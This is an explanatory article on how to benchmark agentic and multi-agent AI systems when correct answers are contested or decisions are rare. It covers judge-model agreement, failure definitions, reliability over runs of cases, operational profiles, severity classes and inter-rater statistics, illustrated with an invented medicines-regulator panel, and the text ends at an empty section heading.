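# How to benchmark the reliability of agentic AI systems when ground truth is contested or decisions are rare

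## Why these systems are hard to benchmark

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps, calling software tools and acting on the results. For example, an airline's service agent looks up a booking, reads the fare rules, and then cancels the ticket or declines to. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass on or combine their outputs to reach one decision. The rule or agent that turns those outputs into the decision is called the aggregator. An organisation therefore deploys more than a model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes what is deployed as an operational system of data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. A changed tool or an outdated document can spoil the result even when the model is capable.

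A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. Each case is one complete occasion when the system must make a decision. Scoring also needs a reference standard, which is the set of judgments or records that evaluators compare with the system's output. These may or may not be correct.

### How an agent gets its score

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes the usual procedure on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Each customer request has a "gold" answer, written in advance, that specifies how the customer database should look at the end. The agent talks to the customer and makes whatever changes it decides on. A program then compares the final database with the gold version and returns pass or fail. The agent's score is the share of passes across all cases, often with several runs of each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*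 (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of average the dominant way to evaluate agents.

Benchmarking assumes that somebody knows the right answer to each case and that there are enough cases for an average to be meaningful.

A benchmark can still produce scores when its reference standard is not the truth. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes evaluations with and without labelled data. With labels, the researchers scored both the agent and a human scientist against them, and passed the agent if it came within a set tolerance of the scientist's score. Without labels, they used the scientist's solution as the reference and passed the agent if all its outputs were close enough to the scientist's. An agent that improved on the scientist by more than the tolerance would therefore fail the second test.

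### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Accuracy is the share of cases on which an output matches the reference standard. Reliability is the probability of working without failure over a stated number of cases under stated conditions. A failure is a decision or action that breaks an acceptance rule fixed before testing. If every wrong answer counts as a failure and errors are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting through ten cases without a failure.

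An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. One agent might fail on the same 20 tasks out of 100 on every run, and another on a different 20 each time. Both score 80%, but only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give to a person. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into twelve metrics, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

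A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. For example, a grader that passes every conversation that ends politely will return the same 100 verdicts each time it is run on the same 100 polite conversations. If 40 of those conversations contain a forbidden cancellation, the grader is right 60% of the time, and rerunning it will never reveal the errors because it measures politeness. Measurement theorists would call this grader reliable because its verdicts are consistent. "Repeatable" is a less confusing word for this, since engineers use "reliable" for a system that works without failure.

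Im found a grader close to this one in practice, using a judge model (a language model that grades another system's output) on 2,160 tau2-bench episodes. When the model judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the gold-answer score on 56.2% of episodes. Gold answers can be wrong, so 56.2% only approximates the judge's accuracy. However, the judge passed at least 10 of the 11 episodes in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy forbade.

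The number of cases a benchmark needs depends on how narrow the confidence interval must be. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated samples. Nine passes in ten cases give an interval from about 56% to almost 100%, whereas 900 passes in 1,000 give one from 88% to 92%. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so running the politeness grader on a million conversations would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong quantity.

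### Four kinds of decision

A case is contested if qualified people still disagree about it after working carefully with the same information. Answers can be settled or contested, and decisions can be frequent or rare. Ordinary benchmarking fails at a different point in each of the four combinations.

| | Frequent decision | Rare decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled answer** | Cancelling an airline booking under written rules. Breaks when the system goes live and the gold answers run out. | Shutting down a nuclear reactor when conditions require it. Breaks at the averaging step. |
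| **Contested answer** | Judging a chatbot's reply to a person in distress. Breaks at the answer key. | Suspending a medicine already on sale. Breaks at the answer key and the averaging step. |

Airline cancellations suit ordinary benchmarking well because the policy determines the correct answer and cases are plentiful. After launch, however, nobody has written gold answers for current customers' cases. Im notes that operators then turn to a judge model and treat its verdicts as a substitute for the benchmark's scoring. The 56.2% agreement between the two suggests that operators should not rely on this substitute.

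Engineers can specify in advance when a reactor should shut down, and anyone can check afterwards whether it did, but they have few real emergencies to test it on. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Evaluators can't confirm that level of reliability by counting successful trials, but when the correct response is known, they can construct artificial cases and score them.

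Replies to people in distress are plentiful, but it is hard to establish which ones are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model-written replies to invented mental-health messages, using a shared rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 they cite as the usual minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different but coherent clinical philosophies: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed cultural context. The average of their scores may not match any of these views. Three raters are too few to show how common such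 disagreement is, but the study shows that it can occur even among trained experts who share a rubric.

Agreement among judge models is no reason to trust them as a replacement for experts who disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three judge models graded models' reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judge models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each judge model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. Part of that weakness must come from the human scores, since an average of three people who barely agree is unreliable.

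When a decision is both contested and rare, expert time limits the benchmark. Contested answers require several experts to spend a long time on each case, while rare decisions require more cases for the same experts to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, for example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days and $3,000 of model credits, then asked the paper's original authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The study covers only two papers because each review took days of work by someone who already knew the question in detail.

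### Checkable and open-ended work

Most published evidence about agents comes from tasks where the correct answer is settled and decisions are frequent, because test designers look for such tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means the scores measure performance on work that is easiest to score.

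Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are discussing whether AI can automate AI research, and they rely on the two-paper study, in which the agents did all the engineering without help but the human authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. METR's November update supports their argument. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

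Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses being worse at something with not improving at it. On a benchmark of conceptual arguments rated by experts, Todd projects that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best score rose from zero in March 2026 to about 16% in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

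The gap is real, but the evidence that it is growing is thin. Two papers graded once cannot show a trend, and nobody has measured the two kinds of work on a common scale. Todd's projection is also limited because it measures progress by closeness to expert ratings, and that measure is only as good as the experts' agreement with one another. Both sides accept that agents are taking on work for which the standard scoring method has no answer key, and this matters more than the dispute to anyone who has to test an agent.

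Open-ended work is not always contested. The two rejected papers were open-ended, and their graders had no doubts about them. Graders can disagree more on closer calls. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. A decision with only two options can also be contested, such as whether to keep a medicine on sale or suspend it.

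### The medicines panel

This example and its figures are invented. A medicines regulator handles 400 safety signals a year. A signal is a pattern of reports or data suggesting that a medicine may be causing harm. Three AI reviewers each read the file for each signal and write an opinion. A fourth agent, the aggregator, combines the three opinions into one recommendation, such as taking no action, strengthening the warnings or suspending the medicine. About 10 of the 400 signals end in a proposal to suspend.

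An overall score is a poor measure of this panel's reliability. If 10 of the 400 signals each year warrant suspension, a panel that never proposed suspension would still be right about it 97.5% of the time, while missing all 10 of the most important cases. If we scored only those 10 cases and the panel got nine right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 56% to almost 100%. Ten years of records would supply 100 cases, but by then the regulator would have replaced the models several times.

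Even a score of "nine right" assumes there is an answer key, and experienced human assessors reading the same ten files would disagree on some of them. The three AI reviewers may disagree too. If they agree, that would be weak evidence that they are right, because if all three run on the same underlying model, they can misread a file in the same way, which is a common-cause failure.

### Three ways an answer can be missing

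Suppose one signal is a cluster of liver failures among people taking a diabetes drug, and the panel proposes suspending the drug. The evaluator may be unable to determine whether the panel was right, for three distinct reasons.

The answer may not be known yet. Liver damage can take years to appear, and if the drug stays on sale, later reports may show whether it caused the damage. The evaluator can record the panel's recommendation now and score it when the data come in.

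Some questions have a correct answer that nobody will ever know. If the regulator suspends the drug, patients stop taking it, and nobody sees how many of them it would have harmed. Statisticians meet this problem wherever outcomes can be observed after some decisions but not others. Figures from a country that kept the drug on sale could be used to estimate the harm, assuming its patients and prescribing are similar enough.

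There may instead be no single correct answer. Two assessors can accept the same estimates of liver failures and of benefit, yet disagree because one gives more weight to patients who have no other treatment. More data on the liver will not resolve that disagreement. In this case, the evaluator can collect each assessor's response set, meaning all the answers that the assessor considers reasonable, and check whether the panel's recommendation falls inside it.

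An evaluator who mistakes a clash of values for a fact not yet known will wait years for outcomes that cannot settle it. Mistaking a factual question for a clash of values is probably worse for patients, because the evaluator may then accept a clear misreading of the evidence as a legitimate opinion. The evaluator cannot tell which situation applies from disagreement alone. If one assessor overlooked a table in the file, the case is contested only if that assessor still disagrees after reading the table.

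## Defining the case, the failure and the claim to be tested

Suppose the supplier of the medicines panel tells the regulator that the panel is "98% reliable". Nobody can test that yet. The supplier hasn't said what the 98% is a share of, which mistakes count, or how many signals the figure has to hold for. The regulator should settle these points before anyone runs a test, because afterwards it is easy to decide that an embarrassing result wasn't really a failure. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, Japan and the European Union, gives evaluators similar advice: write down in advance what the evaluation is for, what it measures and what it leaves out. (As before, every figure about the panel is invented.)

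### What counts as one case

A case needs a defined beginning and end. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the example of a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. A case starts when a customer raises a new dispute. It ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, gives up or is passed to staff, or when the conversation reaches a set length. An evaluator who counted only the conversations that ended in an adequate answer would leave out everyone who gave up.

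For the panel, a case could begin when a signal enters the queue and end when the aggregator either sends a recommendation to the regulator's safety committee or refers the file to staff. The three reviewers' opinions then belong to one case, and so do five repeat runs on the same file. If new reports arrive six months later and the regulator reopens the signal, it makes sense to count a new case because the panel is deciding on different information. The evaluator should still link the two cases, since the panel may well repeat a mistake from the first. The evaluator also has to state whether the agents start each file afresh or keep a memory of earlier ones.

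The choice of unit changes the failure rate. Suppose the panel fails on 8 of 400 signals, makes 50 tool calls per signal, and each failure comes from one bad call. The failure rate is 2% per case but 0.04% per tool call. Pan and colleagues list miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible units for AI systems. The regulator should count cases, because the decision in each case is what affects patients.

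### What counts as a failure

In a contested case, a wrong recommendation is the most obvious failure but the hardest to establish. Many other failures are easier to agree on. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures, whatever the final output. However good its recommendation, the panel has failed if a reviewer agent emails a manufacturer about a suspension that the regulator hasn't announced, or if the panel's summary cites a trial that isn't in the file. Assessors who disagree about suspending the drug can still agree that both of these are failures.

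When assessors dispute the right answer, the regulator can't require the recommendation itself to match it. It could count a failure if no qualified assessor would defend the recommendation after reading the file. This rule is lenient, but it catches clear misreadings of the evidence.

Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning. This rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, an agent's written reasoning may not be the process that produced its answer. It seems safer to fail the panel for errors that someone can check against the file, such as a misquoted death rate, than for reasoning that just looks odd.

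The regulator also has to decide how to score a referral to staff. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when the system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case over. That is sensible up to a point, but the rule needs a cap on referrals, say 60 a year. Otherwise, a panel could get a perfect record by referring all 400 signals without resolving any itself.

Finally, Zhao distinguishes a failure from the verdict that one occurred. If the regulator rewrites its grading instructions and the recorded failure rate halves, the panel may not have improved.

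### Reliability over a run of cases

Let θ (theta) be the probability that the panel fails on one case. It gets through one case without a failure with probability 1 − θ, through two with probability (1 − θ) × (1 − θ), and through n with probability

R(n) = (1 − θ)^n

where R(n) is the reliability over n cases. If θ is 2%, reliability is about 82% over 10 cases and about 0.03% over 400. The supplier's "98% reliable" may therefore be right about a single signal, but the regulator has almost no chance of a year without a failure. It should expect about eight.

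The regulator could tolerate eight badly formatted references a year but not eight missed suspensions, and it might reasonably want a year with no failures that grave. For a 95% chance of no grave failures in a year of 400 signals, θ for those failures would have to be about 0.013%, or one in 7,800.

The formula assumes that θ is known and constant, so it stops applying if someone changes the panel or the mix of signals shifts. It also assumes independence, meaning that a failure on one signal doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. Zhao warns that requests to a language model often share retrieved documents, stored results or service faults, any of which can make failures cluster. Suppose the panel's signals arrive in 40 batches of 10, and each batch has a 2% chance of being completely spoiled by an outdated reference file. The regulator should still expect an average of eight failures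 a year, but because they now come in groups of ten, the chance of a year with no failures is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

### The operational profile

θ also depends on which cases the panel meets. The operational profile is the mix of kinds of case that a system meets in use, with their frequencies. To estimate it, the regulator can take its log of signals for a recent period, sort them by features that staff can see when a signal arrives and that probably affect difficulty, and divide each count by the total. Suppose the log for the last two years holds 800 signals: 560 were further reports of a known side effect, 200 were new suspected side effects, and 40 involved studies that conflicted. The profile is then 70%, 25% and 5%.

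If staff already keep difficult files away from the panel, the panel's log will make the work look easier than it is, so the regulator should count every signal it receives. Estimates for rare kinds of case are also uncertain. If 40 out of 800 cases are of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for its share is about 4% to 7%. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when the log can't support exact frequencies.

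The overall θ is the failure probability for each kind of case, multiplied by that kind's share and added up. Here are two regulators that use the same panel:

| Kind of signal | Failure probability | Share at regulator A | Share at regulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further reports of a known side effect | 0.5% | 70% | 40% |
| New suspected side effect | 4% | 25% | 40% |
| Conflicting studies | 13% | 5% | 20% |
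| **Overall θ** | | **2.0%** | **4.4%** |

Regulator A has an 82% chance of getting through ten signals without a failure, and regulator B has a 64% chance. Neither figure is the panel's "true" reliability. Zhao's main argument is that reliability belongs to a system together with a particular set of users, so a single score for a model can't express it.

Zhao illustrates this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions were of the first kind, the weighted average would be about 87% correct. If only one in ten were, it would be about 59%. The researchers who ran that evaluation assumed their mixes rather than measuring them, so the example shows that the mix can matter a lot, but not how much real users differ. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. If regulator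 B counts an unnecessary warning as a failure and regulator A doesn't, their figures would differ even with identical signals.

The categories in a profile can also be too coarse. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing only the formatting of prompts shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive to formatting, but the regulator should still check whether its files arrive as clean tables, scanned letters or both, and test the panel on each format it receives.

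A deliberately difficult test set doesn't measure reliability by itself, because it doesn't match the profile. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. In nine large IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, fixing 100 such faults prevents only 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A set of unusually hard signals may be the best way to find the panel's weaknesses, but its pass rate estimates reliability only if the evaluator reweights the results to match the profile.

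### How bad each failure is, and who decides

Adams's 5,000-year faults add almost nothing to a failure rate, but a fault that strikes that rarely could still be the most important one to fix if it kills someone. The regulator therefore needs severity classes as well as a failure rate:

| Class | Example for the panel |
|---|---|
| Minor | A reference in the wrong format |
| Serious | A misquoted figure that changes the wording of a warning |
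| Grave | "No action" on a drug that every assessor would suspend |

Suppose one panel fails on 8 of 400 signals, always through badly formatted references, and another fails on only 4, but 2 of those are missed suspensions. The second panel has the better average, at 99% against 98%, but no regulator should prefer it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise objects that accuracy scores count returning the wrong format the same as deleting a company's live database. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

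One alternative is to weight each class of failure and add up the weighted counts. If a grave failure counts as 50 minor ones, the regulator gets a single number that reflects severity. But a supplier could then make up for a missed suspension by correcting 50 references. A weighted score is more useful for choosing between two panels that have both met a separate limit on grave failures.

Each line also needs its own denominator. Two missed suspensions are 0.5% of 400 signals, but 20% of the 10 signals that warranted suspension. Someone has to identify those 10 without looking at the panel's output, because an evaluator who counts only the signals on which the panel proposed suspension will leave out every missed suspension.

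The safety committee, not the supplier, should set the limits, because doing so means deciding how much harm is tolerable. The limits depend partly on how the regulator will use the panel. Princeton University researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone. Zhao adds that the people who grade a system are often not the people it serves, and that evaluators should specify both groups. Here, assessors grade the panel, the committee accepts or rejects it, and the result affects patients.

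### What the two NIST drafts ask for

NIST published two drafts in 2026 that partly address this problem. The January draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and its practices cover the process from defining objectives to reporting results. As Smith (2026) summarises it in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should state how they will use the measurements, which capability they are measuring, whether each benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy, and how uncertain the result is. They should also avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

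NIST's August draft, AI 200-2, is *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), named after test, evaluation, verification and validation. It has no standard list of tests to pass. An organisation states its objectives and then builds its own assessment, using "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate".

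If the regulator chose a public set of medical exam questions, under AI 800-2 it would write down that the questions are only a proxy for judging safety signals. With a TEVV-Athlon, it would first write down what it wants from the panel, such as faster decisions with no extra missed suspensions, and then choose tests. The second approach suits the panel better. Smith reports that the January draft describes automated benchmarks as working best on structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well on subjective tasks or those with a person in the loop.

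Two regulators could each build a TEVV-Athlon for the same panel and end up with results that nobody can compare. Marks sees this flexibility as a strength, because a fixed test encourages organisations to optimise for the score. That worry is fair, but numbers are still needed. The Princeton University researchers pointed out that AI 800-2 concentrates on capability, and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Zhao's proposed assessment record is a better model than either draft for a claim that includes a failure limit, although Zhao wrote it for language-model services and says that a full version for agents still needs research.

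### From "98% reliable" to a testable claim

Following Zhao's format, the regulator could replace the supplier's claim with this one:

> When the mix of signals matches the regulator's log for the last two years, version 4 of the panel has a failure probability per case below 3% for any failure, below 1% for a serious or grave failure, and below 0.1% for a grave failure. It misses fewer than 2% of the signals that assessors who haven't seen the panel's output agree warrant suspension. It refers no more than 15% of signals to staff. The claim covers the next 400 signals and lapses if anyone changes the model, prompts, tools or acceptance rule.

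The safety committee would accept the panel only if the panel met the referral cap and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on each failure rate was below the limit in the claim. This bound is the top of a confidence interval that has no lower bound. In Zhao's billing example, the limit is 2.5%, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The service doesn't pass because the upper bound is above the limit. There isn't enough evidence to accept the service, but it hasn't been shown to be too unreliable.

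The panel is likely to run into the same problem with suspensions. Even if the panel never missed one, the regulator would need about 150 suspension cases to show a miss rate below 2%, which would take 15 years at 10 cases a year. It is better to find this out before testing begins, while the committee can still look for other evidence or decide to leave suspensions to its staff.

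## Building a reference standard when experts disagree

To apply its limit on missed suspensions, the regulator first needs the judgments of assessors who haven't seen the panel's output. In outline, it chooses assessors, has them rate each file separately and without the panel's recommendation, keeps their original ratings, measures how often they agree, and works out the cause of each disagreement. It can then clarify whatever confused them, ask someone senior to adjudicate (decide which rating stands), or preserve the disagreement as part of the reference standard. (The regulator and its figures are still fictional.)

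### Choosing raters and keeping them apart

The regulator's own assessors are the obvious choice of raters, but the regulator shouldn't pick only those whose past ratings match its official position. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI screens the experts whose judgments it turns into automated graders. Candidates work through both ambiguous cases and cases with known scores, and the screeners look at how carefully each candidate reasons rather than whether the candidate's answers match their own.

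Two raters per file can reveal a disagreement but can't show which rater holds the unusual view. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot replies met written medical criteria. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were one-to-one ties. The regulator could have two assessors rate all 400 files and bring in more assessors for any file where either of the first two would suspend.

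The assessors shouldn't see the panel's recommendation, because a fluent argument for suspension could sway them, and the regulator would then be scoring the panel partly against itself. They shouldn't see each other's ratings either, because a junior assessor may follow a senior one. But they should see the same file the panel saw, frozen on the same date.

Im followed similar rules when two people labelled 120 customer-service episodes without seeing any automated grader's verdict. They gave one label for whether the agent had handled the request correctly and another for whether it had followed policy. The raters were Im, who had designed the study, and a colleague from the same organisation, so hiding the verdicts did not make them independent of the project.

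Separate labels would also help the regulator see whether assessors disagree about the evidence or about what to do with it. Assessors could first answer whether the drug causes liver failure, then whether to suspend it.

Raters also need practice on files that won't appear in the test. Jafari and colleagues gave their three psychiatrists a 90-minute session of practice ratings and group discussion, but warn that longer discussion could lead experts to converge on a shared view. The ratings would then measure conformity instead of independent judgment.

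The regulator should never overwrite a rating. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends storing the original annotations next to the adjudicated result. If nobody can read a blurred figure on an invoice, the record should list the possible values or the word "ambiguous", because any single value would be made up. Likewise, a safety file with no liver tests should be recorded differently from one with normal results.

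### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors rate all 400 signals:

| | Assessor B: suspend | Assessor B: don't suspend |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor A: suspend** | 6 | 4 |
| **Assessor A: don't suspend** | 4 | 386 |

They agree on 392 of the 400 signals, or 98%, but two assessors who each picked ten signals at random would agree on about 95%.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for agreement by chance between two raters:

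κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them to cases at random. Each assessor says "suspend" 2.5% of the time, so p_e is 0.025² + 0.975², or about 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

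The assessors agree less often on suspensions than the 98% suggests. Each would suspend ten medicines, but the other agrees on only six of them, or 60%. A panel that matched assessor A on every signal would miss 40% of assessor B's suspensions. The regulator's 2% limit on missed suspensions makes no sense until the regulator resolves these disagreements.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the assessors still split on eight signals, four each way, but both said "suspend" on 196 and both said "don't suspend" on 196. Raw agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. When suspensions are rare, a regulator's kappa therefore isn't directly comparable with one from a task where the answers are evenly balanced. The original estimate is also imprecise, because at least one assessor said "suspend" on only 14 signals. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval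 of about 0.31 to 0.87.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two raters, files that some raters skipped, and answers that fall in an order:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the cases. In this example, D_o is 0.02 and D_e is about 0.049, so alpha is also about 0.59. With three possible answers, the regulator could count "no action" against "suspend" as a bigger disagreement than "strengthen the warnings" against "suspend". Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than expected by chance.

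Researchers commonly require an alpha of at least 0.667 to rely on ratings and 0.8 to draw firm conclusions, but these cut-offs are rules of thumb. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 papers and interviewed ten researchers about how teams label data. They cite a count of 22 published agreement measures and found no consensus on which to use or what value is good enough. The regulator should publish the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

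Agreement among human raters doesn't establish validity either. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters may all misread the concept in the same way. Both assessors may have missed the same drug interaction in some of the 386 files where neither would suspend. If the regulator reviews only disagreements, it will never find these errors, so it should have a new assessor reread a random sample of the agreed files.

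### Finding out why raters disagree

Disagreements that look identical in a table of ratings can need opposite remedies. Harvey and colleagues attribute disagreement to mistakes, unclear instructions, insufficient data or subjective judgment. They cite a study in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay them, though widespread disagreement is more likely to come from unclear instructions or inadequate data. It helps to separate subjective judgments about professional standards from those about values, because the regulator can sometimes settle a question of standards by choosing a rule.

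| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater changes the answer after rereading the same file alone | Correct it and keep the original |
| Unclear instructions | Raters explain the same term differently, and disagreements cluster around it | Rewrite the instruction and rerate the affected files |
| Missing information | Raters name an absent fact that would change their answer | Add it, or make "not enough information" the answer |
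| Different professional standards | Raters read the evidence alike but apply different rules, consistently across files | Adopt one rule openly, or preserve both answers |
| Different values | Raters accept the same facts and rules but weigh harms and benefits differently | Preserve the disagreement |

In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an adjudicator assigns each disagreement to one of four causes: a mistake in applying the protocol, a gap in information or context, a defect in the test item, or a conflict over the concept itself. If clarification resolves the disagreement, it doesn't count as a conflict over the concept. The regulator should therefore check the first three causes first and call a disagreement a clash of values only if none of them explains it.

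The best check for slips is to give raters some of the same files again a few weeks later. If an assessor says "suspend" in March and "don't suspend" in April on an unchanged file, any disagreement with a colleague probably doesn't reflect a settled view. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers that found only 56 reporting how consistent the same rater was over time. Slips may be common even among specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

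Missing information seems to matter more than one might expect. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. A separate group process had tagged many of the prompts by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared the tags with the disagreements:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
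| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, perhaps because the physicians were grading replies rather than treating patients and could agree that a reply had handled an uncertain question well. The result suggests that the regulator should complete its files before it arranges long debates among assessors. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and because no physician graded the same case twice, nobody knows how much of the rest came from slips.

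The pattern of scores across raters can also help explain why they disagree. In HealthBench, knowing which physician gave a grade explained just 2.4% of the variation in grades, so little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. By contrast, Jafari and colleagues found a consistent gap between two psychiatrists on "boundaries", which covered how clearly a chatbot stated its limits. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist scored a reply 4 out of 5, the other scored it 2. Such a regular gap suggests that they were applying different standards rather than making slips.

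### OpenMTB-Audit

A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who use the genetic profile of a patient's cancer to choose a treatment. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, tested AI systems on checking treatment recommendations of this kind. Their benchmark has 500 synthetic lung-cancer cases, of which 200 are sound and 300 contain a planted problem, such as a drug that doesn't match the mutation. The system gives each recommendation one of four labels:

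- **Supported:** the drug suits the cancer, and the file has the information needed to judge it.
- **Partially Supported:** the drug suits the cancer, but something about the patient, such as frailty, means that an oncologist should review it.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence doesn't justify the drug for this cancer.
- **Insufficient Information:** the file lacks a critical fact.

Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the benchmark's labels, the AI systems' answers or each other's ratings. They agreed on 34 (68%), with a kappa of 0.553. The researchers had chosen 30 of the 50 because the AI systems disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary cases might be higher.

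Fifteen of the 16 disagreements concerned whether the file had enough information or whether the treatment was the best one. In seven, one oncologist insisted on details such as earlier treatment, which the label definitions required, while the other accepted the genetic evidence. Three more concerned crizotinib, an approved drug for one rare mutation. The oncologists disagreed about whether approval was enough for "Supported" or whether the drug also had to be the best option. They agreed on 19 of the 20 cases that the benchmark labeled "Unsupported".

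One oncologist matched the benchmark on all 50 cases, which shows that an outside expert can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions describe good practice. The other oncologist may have misunderstood the instructions, or may have understood them and followed normal clinical practice anyway. Ashrafi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but chose not to adjudicate because they wanted to study natural disagreement, which was reasonable for research. A regulator would also want to ask the second oncologist to reread the definition and answer again.

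The AI results show that a combined score can be high even when a model fails on the middle category. The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with four prompting methods each. These eight setups mislabelled between 83% and 100% of the 60 "Partially Supported" cases. One GPT-4o setup got all 60 wrong, labelling 31 "Supported" and 29 "Unsupported", but still scored 90.1 out of 100 for safety. In a real clinic, wrongly labelling a case "Supported" could give a frail patient a drug without the necessary review, and wrongly labelling it "Unsupported" could deny a patient a suitable drug.

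The formula explains the high score. The component for these 60 cases had a weight of only 5%, and it gave full credit for any label except "Supported". A system could therefore call every suitable drug for a frail patient "Unsupported" and lose nothing on that component. The researchers' own rule-based program scored 92.4, barely higher, although it labelled 93% of the middle cases correctly. (They had refined the program using the 50 cases that the oncologists reviewed, so its results aren't an independent test.)

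Both OpenAI models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the score would have the same flaw for any model. The medicines panel also has a middle answer, "strengthen the warnings", and the regulator should report results for each answer separately. Otherwise a panel that never recommends stronger warnings could look safe because it suspends too many medicines.

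### Whether adjudication can settle the matter

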